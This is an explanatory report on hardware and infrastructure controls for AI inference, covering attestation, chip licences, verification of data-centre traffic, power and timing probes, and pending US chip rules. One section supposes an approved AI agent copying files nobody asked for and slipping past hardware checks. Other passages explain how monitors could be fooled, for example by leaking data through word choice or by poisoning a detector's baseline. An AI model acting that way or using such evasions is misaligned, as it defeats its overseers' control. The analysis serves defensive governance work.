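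A long session would cover a night when no approver is available, much as Petrie's multi-day licences would outlast a broken connection. But it wouldn't help the hospital after a crash unless the approval survived a restart. In that case, the server could recover without waking anyone, but a thief who stole it could also restart it and use it until the session ran out.

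## What the mechanisms guarantee and which threats remain

Whether these controls work depends on who is trying to get around them. Encryption prevents a burglar from using a stolen model, but a paying customer can still open it normally. The chip manufacturer could defeat almost every control described in the earlier sections.

### Outside thieves

An intruder who gets into a data centre over the internet may want to steal the weights. Key release is the best protection against this, but it fails if the intruder takes over the key service or exploits a flaw in the approved software, as the attacker at NEAR AI did.

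Attackers may also get into a server through its management controller. In August 2026, researchers disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in the controllers of servers from Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other makers, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Memory encryption should stop an intruder who enters this way from reading a protected model, but the intruder could still switch the server off.

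A burglar who steals the whole machine gets an encrypted model. If the chips need licences, cutting the power also cancels the current licence in both of Petrie's designs, so the burglar would have to defeat the licensing mechanism to use the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari expects well-funded criminals to manage this with selected chips, but not on an industrial scale. Ansari also questions whether Petrie's security blocks are big enough, because 40,000 transistors each may be too few once designers add the defences that smartcards and payment terminals need against similar attacks. Even if the blocks were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of an H100, so the objection applies more to the published design than to the idea.

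Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't need to be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than complying. A burglar can't comply, so he will compare the cost of breaking the hardware with the price of buying or renting chips without controls. As long as such chips are easy to find, moderately strong controls may be enough to deter him.

### Dishonest customers

A dishonest customer can pay for access to an approved model on an approved server and ask the model to help with a fraud. The customer has stolen nothing, attestation succeeds, the licence is valid and the key service works as intended.

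NVIDIA designed its hardware protections for clouds in which strangers share machines, so they are well suited to stopping one customer from reading another's data. They work only if the isolation between customers has no serious flaw.

The useful controls against the fraud itself are ordinary supervision by the provider, such as checking customers' identities, limiting each account's usage and filtering the answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty measures, most of them of this kind, and finds thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. The rating for identity checks falls from adequate to partial to inadequate as the user's resources grow, presumably because a capable attacker can obtain false identities or spread requests over many accounts.

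Most of these measures depend on the provider seeing what the customer does. If customers rent a whole protected server and run their own software on it, the encryption that hides a hospital's records from the provider will also hide their work.

### Insiders

How well these mechanisms protect against an insider depends on what access the insider already has. Under key release, an administrator at the hosting firm who copies the model's file gets only encrypted data. An employee of the model's owner who can edit the key service's policy is much more dangerous. He could approve a program that leaks the weights, and every later check would then pass, because the program would match the policy. A programmer working on the loader could do similar damage by hiding code in its next version.

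The most useful controls against insiders divide approval between people. Requiring two people to agree to a policy change stops one employee from making it alone, and the second person can examine the source code if it is published. A hardware security module prevents an employee from taking a signing key away, although they may still be able to misuse it at work.

All of this assumes that the approvers don't collude and that they read what they approve.

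### The company that runs the server

Attestation with key release works well against an operator who attacks only through software, although it leaves him free to run other models.

Researchers have found that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections its attestation depends on. According to both Ansari and NVIDIA's own documents, the industry's response is that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the scope of these products. A bank renting from a large cloud company may accept that exclusion, since the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little interest in the bank's data, but a regulator that suspects the operator can't accept it so easily.

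In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controls part of a server's infrastructure could change a model's answers after the usual checks had passed. In one demonstration, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them, as 何 reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026). Eclypsium sells tools for securing infrastructure and so benefits from alarm about it, but two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

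Eclypsium describes an "integrity gap" between the model that a server loaded and the one producing the answers (International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). The same weakness makes a launch measurement a poor guide to a server that has been running for weeks. The finding and NVIDIA's reply can both be right, because memory protection helps only on servers where it is switched on. A model owner can insist on it before releasing a key, but someone sending prompts to an ordinary chatbot has no way to require it.

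Somebody also has to check the attestation reports correctly. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, and the research company IDC, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*. Only 18% of organisations had the technology in production and 57% were still running pilots, so inexperience may explain part of the difficulty.

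### Chip makers

A malicious chip maker could get past nearly all of these mechanisms. If NVIDIA signed firmware with a hidden function and published matching reference values, a server running that firmware would pass attestation. NVIDIA states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outside researchers have little public documentation to confirm this with, so buyers mostly take it on trust.

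Even an honest chip maker depends on designers, factories and distributors. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution. Attestation should catch most of these, because they normally lack a key certified by the real manufacturer. A back door added during design or manufacture is much harder to detect, because the chip and its key are genuine. Ansari regards this as the most serious threat from states, because a single alteration could affect an entire production run.

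Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders can audit the logic that enforces the rules. Auditing the design doesn't show whether the factory built the chips to match it. Inspectors can cut open sample chips to look for differences, but finding none in a few samples doesn't prove that every chip matches the design.

### States

A state may attack other people's servers or run its own, and the second case is harder to control. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the servers itself. Ansari rates seventeen as inadequate, mainly because they operate inside a commercial provider's service and a state can build its own. The other three, including TEE attestation, rate as partial. With TEE attestation, the state can't easily forge the signatures, but it might compromise the chip maker's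 keys or the service that checks the reports.

Ansari's earlier paper argues that state laboratories could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. This is a good argument for chip licences, because a state with 10,000 smuggled accelerators would have to defeat the control on each one. It is a weaker argument for locked models, because weights can be copied once they are extracted, so a state might need to defeat only one server that the owner's key service accepts. An owner can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to particular machines in buildings it controls, rather than to any genuine chip.

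For treaties, Ansari proposes a less demanding standard than tamper-proof hardware. If a country attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. It works only if inspectors can reach the chips, know how many there should be and arrive before the cheating has achieved its purpose. A country could run a model for months between inspections, so evidence gathered outside the chip would also matter.

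### An AI system acting without permission

Neither of Ansari's papers treats an AI system as an adversary. Most of the designs above treat an AI model as something to protect or approve, but an approved model may itself misbehave.

Suppose a company runs an approved model as an agent, and the agent starts copying files nobody asked it to. Its weights still match their hash, the firmware is correct and the licence is valid, so no hardware check fails.

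Several mechanisms would still limit what the agent could do next. It couldn't run a copy of its encrypted weights on another computer without the key, and if every session needed a touch on a physical token, it would need a person's help to start more servers. Both protections assume that the agent hasn't taken control of the software inside the protected environment, that nobody is helping it, deliberately or by mistake, and that it has no other computer on which to run a different, freely available model.

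During a session, the main restrictions come from software that limits which tools the agent can use and isolates the programs it runs. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all documented ways to do this, but only OpenAI clearly supplied its own isolated environment. The others largely left customers to build one. According to 何, NVIDIA has announced a security platform intended to resist hardware attacks and keep agents under control. Ma and Forzani's mechanism could slow the chips if somebody noticed a problem.

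### One author's 240 ratings

*Beyond Training* gives the most systematic published ratings of which controls on inference work against which actors. Ansari divides the twenty mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Few are features of chips. For example, "licensing" here means a provider's permission to use a model, and the "off-switch" suspends a customer's account or withdraws a model.

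Each mechanism gets a readiness rating on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already sells the technology it needs | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Important parts are missing; five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | An academic concept | 1 |

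"Currently deployable" is a statement about products, not about how well they withstand attack. TEE attestation is in the near-term group.

A separate matrix rates each of the twenty mechanisms against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of resources, which makes 240 ratings. The next table shows the twelve ratings for TEE attestation. The number in brackets is how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against the same adversary.

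| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that trained the model | Partial (1) | Partial (0) | Inadequate (0) |
| Deployer that serves the model | Partial (9) | Adequate (2) | Partial (0) |
| User | Not applicable (13) | Not applicable (6) | Not applicable (3) |
| Fine-tuner who retrains the model | Partial (1) | Adequate (2) | Partial (1) |

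TEE attestation is therefore adequate in two cases, partial in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. These ratings assume that providers build attestation into their ordinary services, which the four companies had not done when Ansari collected the evidence in May 2026.

A fine-tuner may retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which disables filters and restrictions that depend on the model's trained behaviour. Attestation that covers the weights can still detect the retraining, because it changes their hash.

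Some of the ratings seem inconsistent. TEE attestation is rated adequate against a deployer with moderate resources but only partial against one with few, and the ratings for the fine-tuner follow the same pattern. A defence that stops a stronger attacker should also stop a weaker one, so either some of these ratings are wrong or they reflect something other than the attacker's strength.

To test the readiness ratings, Ansari asked an engineer, Muhammad Babar Imtiaz, to rate seven randomly chosen mechanisms from written descriptions, without seeing the original ratings. He agreed on five, including TEE attestation, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Some of that agreement could be luck, since Ansari had given five of the seven the same rating. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

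kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The unweighted figure is (0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) = 0.53, which statisticians conventionally call moderate agreement. A weighted version, which Ansari chose in advance, treats one-step disagreements as less serious than larger ones and gives 0.74, or substantial agreement. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the adversary matrix, so its 240 entries are one person's judgement.

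Ratings like these can show how an informed reader interprets the public documentation, and they make gaps easy to see. Nobody attacked anything to produce them, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. A difference between "partial" and "adequate" in one cell deserves little weight. The finding about state deployers is stronger because the main reason for it doesn't depend on fine judgement. A country that builds its own service can leave out another company's filters and account checks.

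### What no check on hardware reaches

Even a perfect chip that ran only approved models would not prevent their misuse. It could also fail to detect added tools and memory, which can turn a modest model into a capable agent without changing the hash of its weights. A regulator could therefore approve a model after testing it alone, and people could later use it in a far more capable system.

Chips made before a rule took effect would lack any control that a firmware update couldn't add. A government also can't easily require anything of a foreign manufacturer that doesn't sell in its market. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of how soon chips from such manufacturers could matter. Belfield considers Chinese self-sufficiency in advanced chips "years if not decades away", while Cheung reports that some chips made in China are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If Cheung is right,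 a mandatory control on Western chips might mostly bind buyers who were already inclined to obey, and encourage the others to buy elsewhere.

Consumer hardware is the largest gap. When someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer, no provider can see the requests or cut off the user. Networks such as Petals divide one request among many machines in different places, so volunteers could together run a model too large for any of their own computers, though probably more slowly than an inference server would.

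Ansari's two papers don't resolve this. The September paper says that when models run on private machines, governments have to fall back on controlling the accelerators. The April paper cites research by Puri showing that small models can also be dangerous, and that limits on computation tight enough to stop them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Extending chip licences to laptops and gaming cards would mean regulating a very large number of people to stop a few.

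The gap is also likely to grow. According to Ansari, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year, and the cost of running such a model is falling even faster. A rule for data-centre chips might therefore restrict the most capable models of its day but still leave a well-equipped hobbyist able to match the abilities of the previous year's models.

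### Stolen keys and mass lockouts

Controls on chips also create new dangers. NVIDIA argues that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of the switch could use it against everyone.

The harm depends on which key a thief takes. A thief with the key that signs chip licences could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't use it to stop anyone else's, because under Petrie's design chips stop only when licences fail to arrive. The key that signs firmware would let him do worse, since chips would accept his code as the manufacturer's. That danger already exists, since NVIDIA has to guard such keys today. A licensing system would add another valuable key, which would be harder to protect because the issuer may have to sign thousands of messages a second with it, whereas the internet's root key can stay in a safe for most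 of the year.

Petrie's safeguards include several keyholders, tamper-resistant modules and separate keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys matter because a public key wired into a chip cannot be changed. A thief who stole the matching private key could license that batch for as long as the chips lasted, unless they also had a spare key built in. The signature method may also become obsolete. Ansari reports the Confidential Computing Consortium's warning that when this happens to a cryptographic method built into hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware. Petrie lists quantum computers as one such long-term threat.

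A mass lockout doesn't require a theft. The issuer might suffer a fire, a software fault or a dispute with its government. If licences expire at evenly spread times and operators renew only at the last moment, then:

share of servers that stop = length of the outage ÷ length of a licence

(An outage longer than a licence stops them all.) For an operator with 10,000 servers, a two-day outage would look like this:

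| Length of licence | Servers stopped | Average time left after the issuer withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10,000 | 6 hours |
| 7 days | About 2,860 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | About 670 | 15 days |

Longer licences protect honest operators from the issuer's failures, but they also let dishonest operators run for longer before they have to renew. Operators could build up spare licence time by renewing early, but they could then also keep running for longer if the issuer later withdrew its permission.

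Countries that import their chips fear being deliberately locked out. Ansari describes the power to disable chips remotely as a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would refuse to accept. Even the IAEA has no such power over its members' nuclear plants. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. Requiring unanimity would let any one government stop everybody's chips by refusing, while a majority rule would let some governments license chips against the wishes of the rest.

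Ansari found no prototype of such a system for approving large training runs, the use researchers have discussed most. The unanswered questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't reply. The second question is especially difficult for inference, because a server that answers hospital patients can't wait for a signatory to reply.

Petrie and colleagues' design includes a permanent list of work that chips may do without a licence. This fallback would reduce the harm from a lockout, whatever its cause. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model could keep running if somebody had put it on the list beforehand.

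## Checking AI workloads without trusting the chip

Suppose the United States and China agree to run only approved models, and each wants to check the other's data centres. An American server would attest with a key that NVIDIA had certified, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust that the US government hadn't made NVIDIA vouch for something false. American inspectors would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them, so this doubt could prevent an agreement.

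Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Inspecting the chips wouldn't resolve the distrust, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding circuits, by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

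Cankaya therefore proposes to leave the accelerators untrusted and watch the cables.

### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

The verifier, here the rival state, wants to know what ran in a data centre. The operator wants to keep its weights and its customers' data secret. In Cankaya's design, a single request would leave a trail like this:

1. A customer's question enters through a cable fitted with a tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The answer leaves by the same cable.
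2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else.
4. The operator stores the original traffic, with a list of what each stretch contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
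6. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model on the same input and compare the answers. They also check whether the model is on the approved list.
7. If the computers agree with one another, a short verdict goes to both sides.

Once the verifier holds the hashes, the operator can't rewrite its records.

The sealed room would contain at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three receive the same input and must produce the same output, so a saboteur would have to corrupt them all in the same way. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones, such as the splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

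Rerunning a large model to check an operator's claimed output takes powerful chips, and those chips may be untrustworthy too. Cankaya proposes giving them the input but not the claimed output, so a corrupt chip can't simply copy it. A small, trusted computer then compares the two outputs.

The rerun has to match exactly, and rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The operator therefore has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

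An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or something may have broken, so people have to investigate.

### What 300 checks can find

The verifier can't rerun everything, but it doesn't need to. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

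If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance that it finds no false records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so it has a 95.1% chance of catching at least one. The first two columns of probabilities below come from Cankaya, and the last applies the same formula to much rarer cheating.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | One in a million false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
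| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.0% |

The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula, so checking takes little work even for very large operators. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 1% of that is 170 million requests. Sampling works well against a state that secretly runs a forbidden model for thousands of officials, but it would almost certainly miss a single conversation about building a weapon.

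The calculation assumes honest recording. Traffic that bypasses the tap leaves no hash, so sampling can't find it. The verifier must also choose its sample after the operator has committed to the records, and in a way the operator can't predict. Finally, each check must detect any false record it is applied to. If checks detect only half of them, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%.

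The checks must be independent too. With the simplest taps, a hash doesn't correspond to a whole request, so the verifier might have to ask for long consecutive stretches of traffic. If it examined three stretches of 100 records, and the operator did all its cheating in one long session, each stretch would be almost entirely true or almost entirely false. The 300 checks would be little more effective than three independent ones, with about a 3% chance of catching the operator. The operator's list of contents helps because it lets the verifier pick individual requests from across the record.

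### Proofs instead of a sealed room

In the sealed room, the verifier's own computers handle the operator's secrets, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem, because it is a cryptographic way for the operator to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts such proofs with TEEs, which are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor. The drawback of the proofs is the amount of computation they need.

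According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of an operator's 200,000, could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. In a later note, Cankaya called the draft outdated because it had underestimated how soon these proofs could be useful.

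### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

With an ordinary tap, the operator could still smuggle information out, for example by hiding it in unused header fields or in the timing of packets, the small units in which networks send data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford paper from April, describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway overwrites the unused header fields, releases packets on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents. Some fields need random values, which either side could use to send hidden messages. To prevent that, each side's device commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

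The paper estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. It deliberately assumes the least efficient case, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost roughly €22.5 million, which the paper estimates is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing more packets together would save a lot of space. It would also protect customers, because a single token is easy to guess from its hash when there are only about 200,000 possible tokens.

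The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop the work itself. The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the rerun tolerates small rounding differences, the operator can spell out a message by choosing between almost equally likely words. This could leak an estimated 0.1 bits per token, which for 200,000 busy GPUs comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap. Faking hardware failures to send signals could leak only about a thousand bits a day.

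Nobody has built the gateway. A Python simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while the paper's example cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The paper notes that stock exchanges and armed forces already use network equipment that is fast enough, and estimates that a demonstration would take a small team a few months.

### Timing the GPU's answers

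In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead send puzzles to the GPU itself and time the replies. Three of their four probes keep the chip calculating, so the replies slow down when another program is using the same circuits. On both a T4, a small older GPU, and an H100, larger language models running alongside the probes caused longer delays.

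The fourth probe tests memory. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asked for a calculation that needed it. When the data was in the server's main memory instead, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer, a clear gap across 550 measurements. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out and produced a visible delay. The memory probe hardly affected power use or the speed of other work, but the other three slowed that work noticeably.

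These probes can suggest that a GPU is busy, but they don't identify the model it is running. The memory test is a poor fit for a working inference server, which needs that memory for its own model. It would make more sense for chips that are supposed to be idle. Monfared and colleagues offer the probes as rough indicators, and they set no threshold for raising an alarm and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases.

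### Measuring the electricity

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, object that such probes run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. They examined a power meter outside the chip instead, and found that its readings are a poor measure of how much work was done. In the worst case on A100 GPUs, hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity could go undetected with the meter alone. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could go undetected fell to 5.9%.

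A meter is better at detecting a change in the kind of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

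The detector's accuracy depends on those recordings. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the best-disguised training became undetectable and the verifier got no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator while the recordings were made. The test also used only one small model, so it doesn't show whether the probe could tell an approved model from an unapproved one, which is the harder problem for an inference server.

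### Detection compared with prevention

| | Attestation with a key or licence | Recording and rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust required | The chip maker and its keys | Each side's own computers, plus simple optical parts |
| Timing of the check | Before the work starts | Hours or months afterwards |
| Response to a failure | The server gets no key or licence | Inspectors investigate |
| Equipment | Chips with the right security features | Existing chips, plus taps, storage, sensors and guards |

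Recording relies on deterrence. A state that wants to stay in an agreement won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. Repeated checks raise that chance. At 300 checks a day, an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records has about a 26% chance of getting caught on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

These checks don't stop someone who doesn't mind getting caught. A government that left the agreement could unplug the taps and keep using its chips, whereas chips that needed licences would eventually stop working. A thief who stole a server would also escape the checks, because the taps would stay behind in the building.

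Cankaya wants a system that states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, which would be faster than deploying the new devices that flexHEG needs. But security would then also depend on protecting the building. Inspectors would have to monitor everyone who enters, guard the cabling, check for suspicious radio and sound signals, and take parts away for examination.

### Objections to the MIRI design

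One critic of Cankaya's draft argued that exact reruns would require all software in a data centre to behave identically each time, and that this burden would drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that such repeatability is already normal for inference under fixed conditions. The Oxford paper supports this with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has published software for exactly repeatable inference with supposedly little loss of speed. The critic accepted Cankaya's point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

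False alarms are a harder problem. Checking whether a model is on a list is straightforward, but Cankaya would also use AI programs to judge whether an answer served a forbidden purpose, and these will make mistakes. If such a program wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, 1,000 checks a day would produce about ten false accusations. A cheater could pass off real alarms as more of these errors until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya recognises this danger in the draft and calls for an agreed procedure to separate faults from cheating, but doesn't supply one.

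Another objection is that deterrence works on governments that fear the consequences of discovery, but a misaligned model may not fear them. An approved model that misbehaved through permitted channels would pass these checks, just as it would pass attestation.

Critics also pointed out that the system covers only the data centres a country declares. Cankaya agreed, but considered secret sites more a political problem than a technical one and left them out of the design.

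## What governments and chip makers already require

As of 5 December 2026, no American, European or Chinese rule appears to require a server's hardware to check that someone has authorised its work. Existing rules mostly cover where chips are and who may use them. The few that cover models place duties on companies, which can meet them with ordinary software and paperwork.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Where the chip is | Who uses it | What it runs |
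|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | In force since 19 November | Partly | Yes | No |
| US conditions on chip sales to China | Published in January | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip Security Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | No | No | Yes, through shutdown orders |
| EU AI Act | Law, with some duties postponed | No | No | Partly |
| China's measures on generative AI | Law | No | No | Yes, for services offered to the public |
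| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company policy, no start date given | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's halt system | Company practice | No | No | Yes, within OpenAI |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill's central term, "chip security mechanism", covers any security mechanism that works through software, firmware or hardware, and any "physical security mechanism". The first example given is a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips. A manufacturer could therefore comply without changing the chip, if the Commerce Department accepted audits.

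The department would choose from about four kinds of mechanism, and one would be enough. One option is ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's position from how long it takes to reply. Audits suit data centres that stay off the internet, because their chips can't reply to a remote server.

By the bill's main deadline, one year after it becomes law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. If the bill became law this month, the requirement could arrive as late as December 2027. The first version of the bill, from May 2025, set shorter deadlines.

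The bill applies only to chips abroad, so a server in Texas would not need the mechanism. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which seems to exclude anything that needs a new kind of chip, such as Petrie's security blocks or a flexHEG guarantee processor.

The bill also would not make a diverted chip stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, a page published by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version, under which nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would let a chip run only inside a permitted area. Someone would still have to find a smuggled chip after it was reported.

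Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An operator who knows the date could bring chips back for the day, or fill the racks with something else, as the smuggler in Malaysia did when inspectors came.

The Chip Security Act has its best chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiators were still discussing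 the Chip Security Act as part of the package and that the final text was due in December.

The latest news is from 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Members of his committee want those bills in the defence package. His support makes it more likely that some chip measures will pass, but it doesn't settle which ones or how they will be worded.

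### Finding a chip by timing its replies

In ping-based verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, starts a clock and waits for a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light. If t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, then:

distance from the server ≤ c × t ÷ 2

A reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres from the server. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, and at least 26 through optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The company can delay replies but can't speed them up, so it can make a chip look farther from the server but not nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows down where the chip could be.

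The timing of a signed reply shows only that something holding the chip's key was close to the server. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key and use it to reply from the permitted location while the chip ran elsewhere. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small.

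The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an assessment of these methods in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The assessment compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timing. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only in-person inspections and ping-based verification met all four conditions.

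They then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the costs of ping-based verification and physical inspections. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result still depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers, because it held in every scenario. Feldgoise still calls the limitations of ping-based verification serious and recommends inspections as a follow-up.

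CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from a report in Tech Times. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a detour in the cable or a busy router can easily cause an error of that size. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not always two nearby data centres, and it might not distinguish Singapore from the part of Malaysia just across the water.

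An estimate to within 20 miles is often good enough for export controls, because the question is usually which country the chip is in. It would be much less useful to the owner of a stolen server. If the thief kept the server in the same city, the owner wouldn't know which building to search. If the thief kept it offline, it wouldn't reply to location checks, which might raise an alarm but wouldn't stop the server from running.

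### What NVIDIA will require of overseas neoclouds

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips, for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, so the requirement doesn't cover every foreign cloud company, or a bank or university that buys servers for its own use. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't say what happens to a provider that declines, though the obvious penalty would be to stop selling to it.

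Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as an optional service for keeping large numbers of GPUs working properly. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as power use and temperature, which the operator can see on a website that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA describes three uses for the service: an inventory of the operator's GPUs, reports and alerts about their condition, and attestation.

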